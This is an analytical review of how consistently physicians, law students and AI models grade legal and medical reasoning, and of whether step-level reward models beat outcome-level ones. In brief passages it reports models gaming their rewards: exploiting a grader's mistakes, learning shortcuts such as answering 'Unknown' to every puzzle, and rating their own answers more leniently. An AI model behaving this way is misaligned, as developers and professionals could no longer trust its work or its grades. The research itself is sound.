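In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the facts of such cases and asked it to reason about them and predict the ruling. The model worked from basic instructions, an expert's description of the four steps, or steps it had derived from the Court's official guide. Three senior law students then graded 60 responses to 22 cases, with the Court's own reasoning available for reference. They recorded whether each step occurred and rated its completeness from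 1 to 5. Three models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) followed the same grading instructions.

The students judged whether four steps occurred in each of 60 responses, and they split on only 11 of the 240 labels. Pairs of students agreed 97% of the time on average. Yet a version of kappa for three or more graders was only 0.14.

The reason is that almost every step was present. If two graders each mark a step present 98% of the time, without reading anything, they will agree on 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.02 of the labels, or 96%. That leaves only four percentage points in which to show any skill. The published averages imply that the students marked a step missing 13 times out of 720, which gives

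kappa = (0.9694 − 0.9645) / (1 − 0.9645) ≈ 0.14.

Raina and colleagues call the low kappa an artefact and consider the agreement strong, which is right for steps that were present but not for missing ones. The 13 "missing" marks were spread over 11 labels, and the three students never all agreed that a step was missing. When one student marked a step missing, another agreed only about 15% of the time, so these labels would be of little use for teaching a grader to notice omissions.

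Other coefficients would be much higher for the same data. The *prevalence-adjusted kappa*, which sets chance agreement at 50% for any yes-or-no question, would be 0.94. Gwet's AC1, which assumes little chance agreement when nearly all the labels are the same, would be 0.97. *From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026) uses a related coefficient, AC2, for ratings of extracts from Italian tax judgments, because kappa is unstable when nearly every rating is high. These coefficients avoid kappa's sharp drop, but they can't show whether graders would recognise bad work. Reporting agreement on "present" and "missing" separately is more informative.

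The ratings of completeness had an alpha of 0.09. The students were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. If two graders rated at random, each giving a 5 half the time, a 4 in 35% of cases and a 3 in 15%, they would be within one point of each other 85% of the time. The averages were more dependable than the individual ratings. All three students ranked the expert's instructions best and the basic ones worst, as did all three models.

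The model graders agreed with each other more than the students did, with an alpha of 0.41 for completeness. But the correlation between their scores and the students' average scores was only 0.16 for Claude, 0.24 for DeepSeek and 0.33 for GPT-5.5. Raina and colleagues conclude that the models score in a similar way to each other but do not track human judgement.

That conclusion is plausible but too firm, because the students' average is itself a noisy target. The *Spearman–Brown formula* gives the reliability of an average of k graders as

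kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where r is the reliability of one grader. With r at 0.09, three students have a combined reliability of about 0.23. Even a perfect grader would then be expected to correlate with their average at only √0.23, or 0.48. So 0.33 is less poor than it looks. Still, agreement among models is no substitute for checking them against people.

Reasoning quality barely correlated with whether GPT-5.4 predicted the ruling correctly (0.08). Completeness averaged 4.27 for responses with correct predictions and 4.20 for those with wrong ones. The test could easily have missed a modest relationship, because most ratings were high and only about a fifth of the predictions were wrong. Always predicting a violation would have been right 77% of the time, about as often as the model.

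### Physicians and open clinical answers

Physicians agree fairly well when they check short answers against a reference. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedQADE, a set of 3,800 fill-in-the-blank medical questions, each with answers from five language models. Ten physicians graded the answers to 200 of the questions as correct or incorrect. Pairs of physicians agreed 84.1% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.61. They agreed less when rating the questions as easy, medium or hard, with an alpha of 0.21.

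The prevalence effect appears here too. Physicians agreed on 89.1% of the answers from Gemma 3 4B, a small model that was usually wrong, and on 82.9% of those from a larger Gemma model. Yet kappa was lower for the small model (0.62 against 0.66).

The best model grader, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' majority verdict at a kappa of 0.69. An individual physician agreed with the majority of the other nine at 0.71. So a good model grades short answers against a reference nearly as well as another physician does. But four of the five models that graded their own answers marked them correct 8 to 16 percentage points more often than models from other families did.

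Longer answers are harder to grade. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains realistic health conversations and criteria written by physicians, such as whether a response asks for missing information. OpenAI found that physicians agreed with each other 55% to 75% of the time, depending on the subject, and that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often.

Borgohain and Mariathas reanalysed 60,896 of these judgements. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the items, each being one criterion applied to one response. They marked 77% of criteria as met, so by the usual formula kappa would be about 0.36. Differences between strict and lenient physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades, so replacing unusually strict or lenient graders would hardly improve agreement. Differences between criteria explained another 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular combination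 of physician, criterion and response, or was random.

Missing information had a clearer effect. A separate group of physicians had classified the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Items on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

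Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference, possibly because physicians can agree that a response should admit uncertainty even when they don't know the answer themselves. When context is missing, each grader has to imagine the rest of the case, and two graders may imagine different patients. In the chest-pain case, the note might omit when the pain began, which determines whether one troponin test is enough. Such gaps cause disagreement much as a vague criterion does, and a developer can fill them. But the classification explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of the disagreement would remain.

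Physicians agreed more closely in a newer Chinese study, *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026). Two groups of physicians judged the same 82,500 items, with 30 yes-or-no criteria for each response. Their macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met") averaged 0.77 across the 11 models whose responses they judged, compared with a range of 0.57 to 0.73 across subjects in HealthBench. Because both groups marked slightly over half the criteria as met, a macro-F1 of 0.77 implies a kappa of about 0.54. Part of the improvement may come from the checkers in each group, who could have caught annotators' slips.

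Graders agreed least on responses from Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. These responses were often plausible but left something implicit, such as when the patient should seek emergency care. Careful graders can reach opposite verdicts when a criterion is unclear about whether an implied warning counts.

### Lack of knowledge or faulty reasoning

Graders who agree that an answer is wrong can also disagree about the type of error if the boundary between categories is vague. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, had two fourth-year clinical students classify 500 wrong answers to medical exam questions. The categories were lack of knowledge (the model stated a false medical fact), faulty reasoning (its facts were mostly right but its logic was not) and overthinking (it usually got the question right but failed this time). The students' classifications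 agreed with a kappa of 0.61. Most of their disagreements were between lack of knowledge and faulty reasoning.

Language models had more trouble with that boundary. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with earlier labels from the smaller Claude Haiku at a kappa of 0.30, and with Claude Sonnet at 0.28. These figures can't be compared directly with the students' 0.61, because the models did not have to identify overthinking, on which people and the automatic labels agreed 94% of the time.

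Missing knowledge and faulty reasoning are hard to tell apart. A doctor who concludes "His troponin is normal too, so he has not had a heart attack" may not know that troponin takes hours to rise, or may know this and fail to apply it. Either way, the unstated assumption that a normal troponin rules out a heart attack is false, and the text doesn't show which explanation is right. Developers could merge the two categories if they only need to know whether the step is sound. If they want to choose a remedy, such as a medical search tool or more training in reasoning, they need the distinction and should ask for evidence of it.

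Liu also tested how such disagreement affects a trained classifier. Randomly swapping 37% of the two disputed labels reduced its accuracy from 66.3% to 60.7%, which removed about a third of its advantage over guessing (50%). Unlike these random swaps, the models' disagreements mostly ran in one direction. Where Haiku chose "faulty reasoning", Sonnet and Opus each chose "lack of knowledge" about 56% of the time. A classifier trained on Haiku's labels would learn to separate the two categories as Haiku does, and training on more of Haiku's labels would not correct this.

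### Checklists and overall ratings

Medical schools had to choose between narrow and broad questions long before AI developers did. In an objective structured clinical examination, candidates move between stations and perform a task at each, such as interviewing an actor who plays a patient. Examiners either tick items on a checklist or give overall ratings of qualities such as organisation and skill.

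In an examination of surgical skills, Regehr, MacRae and colleagues (1998) found that experts' overall ratings were more consistent from one station to the next than checklist scores and distinguished better between levels of training, even though checklists look more objective. Adding a checklist to the overall ratings did not improve them (*Comparing the Psychometric Properties of Checklists and Global Rating Scales*).

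*OSCE Checklists Do Not Capture Increasing Levels of Expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared 14 medical students, 14 trainee family doctors and 14 experienced family doctors, who each interviewed two actors playing patients. The experienced doctors got the best overall ratings but the worst checklist scores. An experienced doctor may need only a few well-chosen questions, but the checklist gives a point for each expected question asked, so the doctor misses points for questions they had good reason to skip.

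Later evidence is less one-sided. Ilgen, Ma and colleagues (2015) reviewed studies that used both checklists and overall ratings in simulated clinical tasks. Examiners agreed almost equally well with either method, with a pooled reliability of 0.81 for checklists and 0.78 for overall ratings. Overall ratings were more consistent across stations, at 0.80 compared with 0.69 for checklists. So dividing a performance into small items did little to improve agreement, at least among examiners with some preparation for the task.

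*ClinConsensus* may have a problem similar to the one Hodges and colleagues found. Zheng and colleagues had physicians answer 285 cases and other physicians grade the answers. The physicians' answers met 34% of the criteria, while the 11 models' answers met 40% to 52%. Perhaps the physicians kept to what mattered and the checklist rewarded length. But the scores are not strictly comparable, because GPT-5.1 graded the models and people graded the physicians. Also, 80 of the 135 physicians who wrote or graded these answers were residents. Nobody gave the answers an overall rating, which would have been the most direct check.

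### Whether narrow questions help

Three more studies help to compare types of question. Piccioli and colleagues had two experts in tax law list the issues that a court decided and the legal sources relevant to each. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, had three people with legal training read 220 US Supreme Court opinions and answer 14 questions about each, such as whether it leaned towards natural law (law rests on moral principles) or legal positivism (law is whatever recognised institutions enact). Du, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, tested agents that look up records and question simulated patients, and compared a model's grades with those of trained annotators who were not physicians.

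In the table, "about" marks a kappa estimated from the published rates. F1 measures the overlap between two graders' lists or labels.

| Field | What the graders had to decide | Source | Agreement | Kappa or alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Does the response contain the court's decision on each issue? | LEGIT | – | 0.87 |
| Law | Which legal sources bear on this issue? | Piccioli and colleagues | F1 97% | – |
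| Law | Which issues did the court decide? | Piccioli and colleagues | F1 88% | – |
| Law | Does this step of the test occur? | Raina and colleagues | 97% | 0.14 |
| Law | How complete is this step, from 1 to 5? | Raina and colleagues | 87% within one point | 0.09 |
| Law | Which legal philosophy does the opinion reflect? | Zheng and colleagues | 69% | 0.47 |
| Medicine | Is this step sound, given a proposed label? | MedPRMBench | 85% | 0.69 |
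| Medicine | Is this short answer correct? | Philipp and colleagues | 84% | 0.61 |
| Medicine | Why is this answer wrong? | Liu | – | 0.61 |
| Medicine | Does the response meet this criterion? (*ClinConsensus*) | Zheng and colleagues | F1 77% | about 0.54 |
| Medicine | Does the response meet this criterion? (HealthBench) | Borgohain and Mariathas | 78% | about 0.36 |
| Medicine | How hard is this question? | Philipp and colleagues | – | 0.21 |
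| Research | Which of two plans is better? | Goel and colleagues | all three experts in 33% of cases | about 0 |
| Agents | Does the response meet this item? (model against people) | Du and colleagues | 95% | about 0.89 |

The table omits GPT-4o's result as a grader in Mishra and colleagues' study because that result doesn't account for false alarms. The estimate for research plans assumes that each expert had to choose one plan. If three experts independently preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, all three would agree in 37% of cases, slightly more often than they actually did.

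The fairest comparisons of narrow and broad questions come from studies that asked the same people both. The tax experts agreed more about sources than about issues, and MedQADE's physicians agreed far more about whether an answer was correct than about how hard the question was. Both results suggest that graders agree more on narrow questions, though the difference between the tax experts' two scores is uncertain because it rests on only 20 shared judgments. The Strasbourg study adds little to this comparison because nearly all its labels were positive.

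The tax experts disagreed mainly about where one issue ends and the next begins. One listed 47 issues and the other 37, and all 37 matched an issue on the longer list. Two graders who agree about what a text contains can therefore still list different numbers of issues because they divide it differently.

But narrow questions don't guarantee high agreement. HealthBench's criteria are yes-or-no questions, yet its physicians agreed less, after correcting for chance, than the readers who looked for a judge's philosophy. A short criterion can still require a difficult judgement, such as whether a response gives "enough" context. Most of the questions with high agreement asked graders to find or match something definite: a decision in a response, a source in a judgment, or an answer that means the same as a reference. Agreement was high throughout the agent test, but it was lowest (91% to 94%)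 for items about using information from earlier in the conversation.

### What the remedies can do

Averaging several graders' scores works well against slips. The Spearman–Brown formula gives a combined reliability of about 0.82 for three graders as consistent as MedQADE's physicians. Reaching 0.80 on the Strasbourg completeness ratings would take about 40 law students, so defining the scale more clearly would make more sense.

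For most of MedQADE, two physicians graded each answer, and a third graded it if the first two had not reached a verdict. This gave a label to 92% of the unresolved answers, but that figure is weak evidence of agreement. A third vote always breaks a tie unless the third physician abstains, so the label depends on which physician happened to be third.

Adding more model graders may not help, because they can share mistakes. When Philipp and colleagues searched for the best combination of graders, five models voting together did no better than Gemini 3 Flash alone.

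When graders have a reference text, as in LEGIT, they can make part of the judgement by checking for a match. This probably explains much of the agreement in MedQADE. A reference helps less when graders must judge a matter of degree. The law students had the Court's reasoning in front of them and still disagreed about how complete each step was.

A reference can also depend on facts the writer could not have known. In *Tergek v Türkiye*, a case about printouts sent to a prisoner, the Court accepted that the interference had a legal basis partly because neither side disputed it. GPT-5.4, which had not received the parties' submissions, leaned towards finding the interference unlawful, but its conclusion was vague. Graders should mark down the vagueness, but not the failure to use a fact missing from the input.

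Practising together can help graders read the criteria the same way. The tax experts discussed ten judgments together, graded ten more independently, compared results and then finalised their guidelines. MedQADE's physicians had written guidelines but did not practise together. Joint practice might have raised their agreement.

**Keeping the spread of opinions.** Zheng and colleagues kept all three readers' labels for each Supreme Court opinion instead of settling on one. A developer can train a grader on such data directly. If a share q of the experts pass a step and the grader predicts a probability p, training minimises

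−[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)],

which is lowest when p = q. If six of ten doctors would send the man home, the grader learns to give that decision 0.6, whereas a majority vote would give it 1.

This suits differences of opinion, but it also preserves disagreement caused by slips and vague wording. It also needs enough graders. About 94% of HealthBench's items had only two, and a one-to-one split could mean that the profession is divided or that one person misread the response. In reinforcement learning, a model would still earn more reward by always choosing the more popular option. To accept both options, the developer has to give the same reward to every option with enough expert support.

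**Letting graders abstain.** MedQADE's physicians could abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine model graders abstained at most 0.51% of the time overall, and Gemini 3 Flash never did. A model that always gives a verdict may still be accurate, but developers can't use its abstentions to find the cases that need a specialist.

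Abstaining also has a drawback, because the hardest questions lose the most labels. A grader trained on the remaining labels sees too few difficult cases, unless the developer sends the skipped ones to someone with the right expertise. Graders may abstain because they lack expertise or because a case is too close to call. If they have only one button for both, the developer can't tell whether to look for a specialist or record that specialists are divided.

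## Does step grading beat outcome grading?

Many reported gains from step grading come from comparisons in which several things changed at once. For example, LegalReasoner's correction stage can look up statutes, and training on the full LEGIT score took more than twice as long as training on the final order. Pan and colleagues point out that the reward, training algorithm, data labelling and sampling method all affect the result, so gains are hard to interpret and even harder to reproduce.

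A fair comparison of step grading and outcome grading uses the same base model, the same responses and the same amount of computation for both. It should also count the time experts spend on labeling, since an expert who grades every step of one legal analysis could perhaps have checked the conclusions of ten. And it needs a measure that neither method used in training, because a model trained on final answers or a list of criteria has an advantage when it is tested on the same thing.

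The answer may also depend on what the grades are for. A developer choosing among finished answers needs only a good ranking. In training, the model adapts to the grader and can exploit its mistakes. A doctor or lawyer reading the answer needs to know where the faults are, even if the conclusion is right. A method that is good for one of these uses can be bad for another. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with mathematics, human step labels were the best of three kinds for finding mistakes but the worst for choosing among eight answers.

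### VersaPRM: step grading in 14 subjects

*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended step grading to the 14 subject areas of MMLU-Pro, which include law, history, health and engineering. The questions are college-level multiple choice. Zeng and colleagues mostly used a weighted vote, in which each answer counts in proportion to its reward model score.

Process reward models trained on mathematics helped little in other subjects. With 16 answers per question, one of the best improved on a plain majority vote by 4.8 percentage points in mathematics, but by only 0.3 points in philosophy and 0.2 in history.

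To train a broader reward model, the researchers had a small Llama model write up to 16 solutions to each of 5,750 questions. A larger Llama model then looked for the first bad step in each solution. In law, the resulting reward model, VersaPRM, improved on a majority vote by 7.9%, compared with 1.3% for the mathematics model. Familiarity with the question format doesn't explain this, because a reward model trained on an equally large random sample from all subjects did better than one trained on the mathematics questions alone, even slightly better in mathematics.

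The step labels were rough. The researchers checked 90 solutions by hand and agreed with the labelling model on 83% of those it had passed and 70% of those it had failed. They estimate that about three quarters of the solutions have correct labels. The model's instructions defined good and bad steps and gave the correct answer. Without the definitions and the answer, agreement fell to 7% on the solutions it had first passed and 62% on the others. The model also had to mark a step as bad if the step contradicted the correct answer, so these step labels are partly outcome labels.

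VersaPRM is good evidence that a step grader for law needs training on more than mathematics. It doesn't show whether step grading beats outcome grading, because Zeng and colleagues compared process reward models only with each other and with majority voting.

### Four reward models trained on the same solutions

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, made the missing comparison. They took the VersaPRM data and trained four kinds of reward model on it:

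- The *outcome classifier* reads a whole solution and gives one score, the probability that the final answer is right.
- The *step classifier* scores each step, and the lowest score counts.
- The *outcome critic* writes out a check of the whole solution, then says whether the answer is correct.
- The *step critic* writes a verdict on each step, stops at the first one it considers wrong, and then says whether the solution is correct.

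A critic writes M separate checks of each solution, and its score is the average probability of a "yes" at the end:

score = (1/M) Σ p(yes) / [p(yes) + p(no)].

In mathematics, where the reward models were trained on PRM800K's human labels, the step classifier beat the outcome classifier, as in Lightman and colleagues' study. Both critics did better than the classifiers, and the outcome critic was slightly better than the step critic at choosing among answers. The outcome models also had an unusual advantage there, because a solution counted as correct only if the human labellers had approved every step.

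Step grading no longer beat outcome grading outside mathematics. The table shows how often each reward model picked a correct answer from 16 attempts at each of 2,063 MMLU-Pro questions. Five models wrote the answers, and the reward models had 14 billion parameters.

| Model that wrote the answers | Majority vote | Outcome classifier | Step classifier | Outcome critic | Step critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
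| SmolLM3, 3 billion parameters | 48.4% | 61.1% | 60.3% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 62.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 70.1% | 67.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 57.5% | 64.9% | 64.9% | 70.0% | 64.3% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 55.0% | 61.9% | 61.3% | 64.6% | 62.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 72.0% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 76.0% | 73.8% |

The two classifiers always scored within a point of each other. The outcome critic scored highest every time, 2 to 6 points ahead of the step critic. Lee and colleagues call the step critic uncompetitive, which is a little harsh, since it beat both classifiers on answers from Gemma and from the largest Llama model. The overall pattern was the same when they built the reward models on two other base models.

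Lee and colleagues also tried the reward models on new examinations without further training. The outcome critic did best on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The other tests were MedQA for medicine and LEXam, which comes from 340 law exams, for law. On MedQA and LEXam, both critics clearly beat both classifiers. The outcome critic beat the step critic on answers from SmolLM3, but the two were about equal on answers from Gemma. The researchers left out the other three models that wrote answers because those answers were worse than random guesses. There is therefore less evidence for medicine and law than for the 14 subjects together.

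The outcome models in this study read the whole solution, not just the final answer, and the outcome critic was instructed to verify the solution step by step. To find out whether the outcome models used the reasoning, the researchers replaced the intermediate steps of some mathematics solutions with steps from other solutions. The models then judged the solutions much less accurately, so they had been relying on the steps. Since both kinds of grader look at the reasoning, the study compares two ways of labelling and scoring it.

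### Noisy labels and missing long solutions

Step grading may have had weak results because the machine-made step labels were noisy. Outcome labels are nearly always right, since they only require comparing the final answer with the key. To measure the effect of noise, Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of the human step labels in PRM800K. The step classifier's accuracy fell sharply, while the step critic was less affected.

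A newer model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, relabeled the steps from MMLU-Pro and replaced about 60% of the labels. With the new labels, the step classifier's accuracy at choosing among 16 answers rose from 65.6% to 66.6%, 1.2 points above the outcome classifier's 65.4%. The step critic's accuracy rose from 64.3% to 64.8%, still far below the outcome critic's 70.0%. Bad labels may explain why the step classifier had no lead over the outcome classifier, but they don't explain the outcome critic's lead over the step critic unless Gemini's labels were nearly as bad as the old ones.

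The outcome critic also trained on more data than the step critic, 171,780 critiques compared with 94,156. Another model wrote these critiques, and the researchers kept only those whose verdicts matched the labels. An outcome critique has to match one label, while a step critique has to match every label up to the first mistake, so the filter kept 51% of the solutions for the outcome critic and 28% for the step critic.

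Long solutions were the most likely to be filtered out, since they give a critique more chances to disagree. In engineering, only 13.5% of the solutions were left to train the step critic. The step critic tended to improve less on a majority vote in subjects where its training solutions differed more in length from the test solutions (a correlation of −0.63).

When the researchers relaxed the filter, it kept 45.5% of the solutions, but the step critic's accuracy rose by only half a point. The amount of data was apparently not the main problem. However, the relaxed filter still removed many long solutions, and it let in critiques that had marked the wrong step as incorrect.

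### Right answers after a wrong step

The first-error rule is another possible cause. In 15.3% of the ProcessBench solutions, people had marked a step as wrong but the final answer was right. Lee and colleagues treated these as cases of recovery and had each reward model predict whether the answer was correct. The step models did particularly badly. Enlarging the base model from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters improved the outcome models but made the step models worse, perhaps because a larger model learns the first-error rule more thoroughly.

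This is a weakness if the aim is to pick right answers. But a right answer after a wrong step doesn't prove that the writer noticed the mistake. A step grader can lose points in this test for correctly rejecting faulty reasoning, as it can in best-of-N selection.

### How errors grow with length

Lee and colleagues also prove theorems about what happens as solutions get longer. Suppose a solution has T steps, and let uₜ be the true probability that step t is correct if all the earlier ones are. The probability that the whole solution is correct is then the product u₁u₂…u_T. A process reward model estimates each factor as ûₜ and multiplies the estimates, so its error on a logarithmic scale is a sum:

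Δ = Σ (log ûₜ − log uₜ).

The theorem for the step classifier makes three assumptions about the random part of these errors:

- Its variance, averaged over the steps, is at least σ².
- Errors more than k steps apart are uncorrelated, and the covariance of closer ones is never below −ρ, so errors can't cancel out too well.
- σ² is greater than 2kρ.

It follows that

E[Δ²] ≥ (σ² − 2kρ)T.

If the bracket equals 0.01, the expected squared error is at least 0.05 for five steps and at least 0.5 for fifty. The bound for the step critic is higher because writing out a check adds randomness at each step. For outcome models, the researchers assume that the variance of the error has a limit that doesn't depend on length, and conclude that the squared error does too.

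The mathematics is sound, but it is only weak evidence against step grading. The outcome models' advantage comes mostly from the assumption about their errors, and a model that has to judge a hundred steps at once might well become less accurate too. The theorem also multiplies the step scores, whereas the main experiments used the lowest one. Finally, it assumes that a correct ending requires every earlier step to be correct, which rules out the recoveries from mistakes that Lee and colleagues give as another reason for the step models' failure.

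The measurements are more persuasive. As solutions got longer, the step models became much worse than the outcome models at predicting whether the answer was right. Lee and colleagues also compared each subject's average number of steps with how much the reward models improved on a majority vote.

| Reward model | Correlation between length and improvement |
|---|---|
| Outcome classifier | 0.32 |
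| Outcome critic | 0.40 |
| Step classifier | −0.06 |
| Step critic | −0.61 |

With 14 subjects, a correlation must be above about 0.53 or below about -0.53 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and only the step critic's is. That correlation could mean either that long solutions are harder for the step critic to judge or that it was trained on too few of them.

### Limits of the comparison

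The largest reward models had 14 billion parameters, and a much larger one might make fewer mistakes at each step. Lee and colleagues trained all four models by imitation alone, though reinforcement learning made a large difference to the judges in *StepWiser*. They also didn't let the graders use tools, such as the search in Med-TIV.

Most of the questions were multiple choice. A critic can answer such a question itself and compare its answer with the solution's, so it may do well without finding the exact fault. A research plan or a legal memo has no short answer to compare.

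A classifier took 0.0005 seconds of computing time per solution, the step critic 0.031 and the outcome critic 0.057. The step critic was faster than the outcome critic mainly because it stops early. The researchers recommend the outcome critic for long solutions and mixed subjects if the developer has enough computing power, and the step classifier for short solutions with clean labels. That advice fits their results, but it applies only to choosing among answers.

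### The right verdict with the wrong evidence

*Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* shows what choosing by final answers can miss. In it, Lee, Yates and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge whether faults in a gene cause a disease. Experts at the Clinical Genome Resource, an international project, rate these links on a scale from "no known disease relationship" to "definitive". They also record the kinds of evidence behind each rating, such as whether animals with the faulty gene develop the disease, or whether restoring the gene reverses the damage.

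In the main system, a supervisor model reads the abstracts and sends articles to specialist agents, each of which looks for one category of evidence. The supervisor then gives the rating. Only the supervisor learns. If its rating is d places away from the experts' rating, the outcome reward is

4(1 − 0.5d).

The process reward depends on whether the supervisor sent the right articles to the right agents. If s is the F1 score for these choices, the reward is

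8s³ − 4,

minus a small penalty for malformed requests. A perfect set of choices earns 4, but a set with an F1 of 0.5 earns −3, almost as little as a useless one. One version of the supervisor trained on the outcome reward alone. A hybrid version gave equal weight to both rewards.

The test had 220 gene–disease pairs, reviewed by expert panels whose work was not in the training data. *Evidence F1* measures the overlap between the evidence the system found and the evidence the experts recorded.

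| Model size | Training | Accuracy of the rating | Evidence F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | None | 0.314 | 0.353 |
| 1.7 billion | Outcome only | 0.786 | 0.184 |
| 1.7 billion | Hybrid | 0.750 | 0.501 |
| 4 billion | None | 0.195 | 0.417 |
| 4 billion | Outcome only | 0.732 | 0.392 |
| 4 billion | Hybrid | 0.732 | 0.520 |
| 8 billion | None | 0.218 | 0.469 |
| 8 billion | Outcome only | 0.705 | 0.396 |
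| 8 billion | Hybrid | 0.718 | 0.542 |

Outcome-only training made the smallest model far more accurate but nearly halved its evidence score. The model may have learned shortcuts, such as which ratings are most common. A geneticist using it would often get a correct rating with poor supporting evidence, and couldn't easily update that rating when new studies appeared.

Adding the process reward more than reversed the damage but did little to improve the ratings themselves. The researchers also trained a single model that finds the evidence and gives the rating without specialist agents. Across both designs, hybrid training was more accurate than outcome-only training in four of six comparisons, but no difference exceeded eight of 220 cases.

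The evidence score is not neutral. In the single-model design, the process reward was based on the same kind of score, so the hybrid version's higher result (0.557 to 0.575, against 0.164 to 0.300) is unsurprising. The supervisor's process reward covered only which agent should read which article, while the test covered what the agents then found, so the two were only indirectly related. The process reward also used expert records that the outcome reward did not. The experiment therefore supports grading steps if such records already exist, but not necessarily paying experts to create them.

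Adding step grades also tended to help in other training studies outside mathematics. FaithMed found clear gains in medicine, and LEGIT and LexReward found smaller ones in law. Fan and colleagues did not compare MAPLE with a trained outcome grader.

### Process rewards that gave no useful signal

Step rewards can also fail completely. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) built two sets of puzzles that require no outside information. In one set, the model works out the price of a dish from a chain of price comparisons. In the other, it decides whether a conclusion follows from a list of rules. In half of the puzzles, the researchers broke the chain of reasoning, and the model had to say that the answer couldn't be determined.

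They tried a wide range of process rewards on three models with up to 3 billion parameters. They split the reasoning into steps at sentence ends, line breaks or tags the model wrote. The grades came from a language model, from a program that compared intermediate values with the correct ones, or from the model's uncertainty. They combined these grades with the outcome reward in several ways, but none gave the models a useful signal on either set of puzzles. Suitable rewards were very hard to design, and even a plausible one for the price puzzles did not carry over to the logic puzzles.

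This is surprising, because a program can check each intermediate price exactly, while no grader can check a clinical inference that way. But the paper describes these attempts briefly and gives no scores, so we can't tell how close any of them came to working. The models were small, and the puzzles were hard enough that outcome rewards failed too. Outcome-only training led all three models to answer "Unknown" to every price puzzle, which is correct for exactly half of them.

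This kind of training compares several attempts at the same puzzle, so the model learns nothing when every attempt fails and earns the same reward. The researchers solved this by adding a correct worked solution to every group of attempts. Accuracy on the price puzzles rose from 50% to between 61% and 99%, depending on the model. A worked solution also contains information about the steps, so the gain can't be credited to outcome grading alone. The result suggests that showing a model good steps can work where grading its own steps doesn't.

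### When outcome data can be enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that under certain conditions a learner can recover useful step rewards from total rewards alone. Outcome grades can therefore contain enough information to learn from without step grades, even on long tasks.

The idea is that different attempts overlap. If two attempts are identical except for one action, and one earns 0.3 more than the other, the difference must come from that action. Suppose there are n recorded attempts of H steps each, and each comes with only a total reward R. The learner looks for the step rewards r that best fit the totals:

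minimise Σ [r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_H, a_H) − R]²,

where s is a situation, a is the action taken in it, and the sum runs over all the attempts. It then uses these rewards to estimate how well a new model would do. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of this estimate is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) √(C log(N/δ) / n),

where N is the number of candidate reward functions. C measures *coverage*: it is the largest ratio between how often the new model takes an action in some situation and how often the recorded attempts did. The error shrinks as n grows. Doubling the number of steps can require eight times as many attempts for the same guarantee, which is expensive but far from hopeless.

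C compares single actions rather than whole attempts, which is the important part of the proof. Suppose a new model is twice as likely as the old one to take the right action at each of 20 steps, and its earlier choices don't affect the situations it meets. The ratio is 2 for each action but 2²⁰, or about a million, for the whole sequence. Researchers had feared that learning from outcomes would depend on the larger number.

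The result has four main conditions:

- The total reward is the sum of the step rewards.
- The true reward function is among the candidates.
- The recorded attempts cover the actions the new model will take, so C is not too large.
- The current situation contains everything that matters for what happens next, however the learner reached it.

The last two are hard to meet together when a language model writes text, because the situation includes every word so far and two different texts never reach the same one. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that C then becomes essentially the ratio for the whole text, which can be enormous. The theory suits agents better, since two attempts can reach the same web page by different routes. GiGPO relies on this kind of overlap.

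The first condition causes trouble in medicine and law. An answer key records whether the diagnosis was right, which is not a sum of grades for the reasoning. In the chest-pain case, the unsound inference from an early troponin test earns full marks because the man has reflux. Outcome grading could still discourage this habit if the training data included enough patients who had the same early result but were having heart attacks. A set of exam questions may have very few.

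The theory shows that a lack of step labels needn't be a fundamental obstacle to getting good outcomes, not that outcome grading finds every bad step. Where outcome grading does worse, Jia and colleagues suspect the training methods are the cause.

They also study step rewards that developers compute from rollouts. Rewarding an action's *progress*, the change it makes to the expected outcome, leads to the same best behaviour as rewarding the outcome, but rewarding its *promise*, the expected outcome after the action, can lead to worse behaviour. This gives agent developers a theoretical reason to prefer progress over promise as a reward.

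### Finding faults for a reader

If the grader is accurate and seldom raises false alarms, step scores can show a reader where to look, which an outcome classifier's single score can't.

An outcome critic is harder to classify as step or outcome grading, because its written critique may point to the faulty step. Lee and colleagues' training didn't ensure that it would. They kept a critique if its final verdict matched the answer key, so one that rejected a wrong answer for a bad reason could stay in the training data. Outcome grading of solutions has the same weakness, since it can accept a right answer reached by bad reasoning. The high scores for choosing answers are therefore weak evidence that a lawyer could rely on the critic's explanations.

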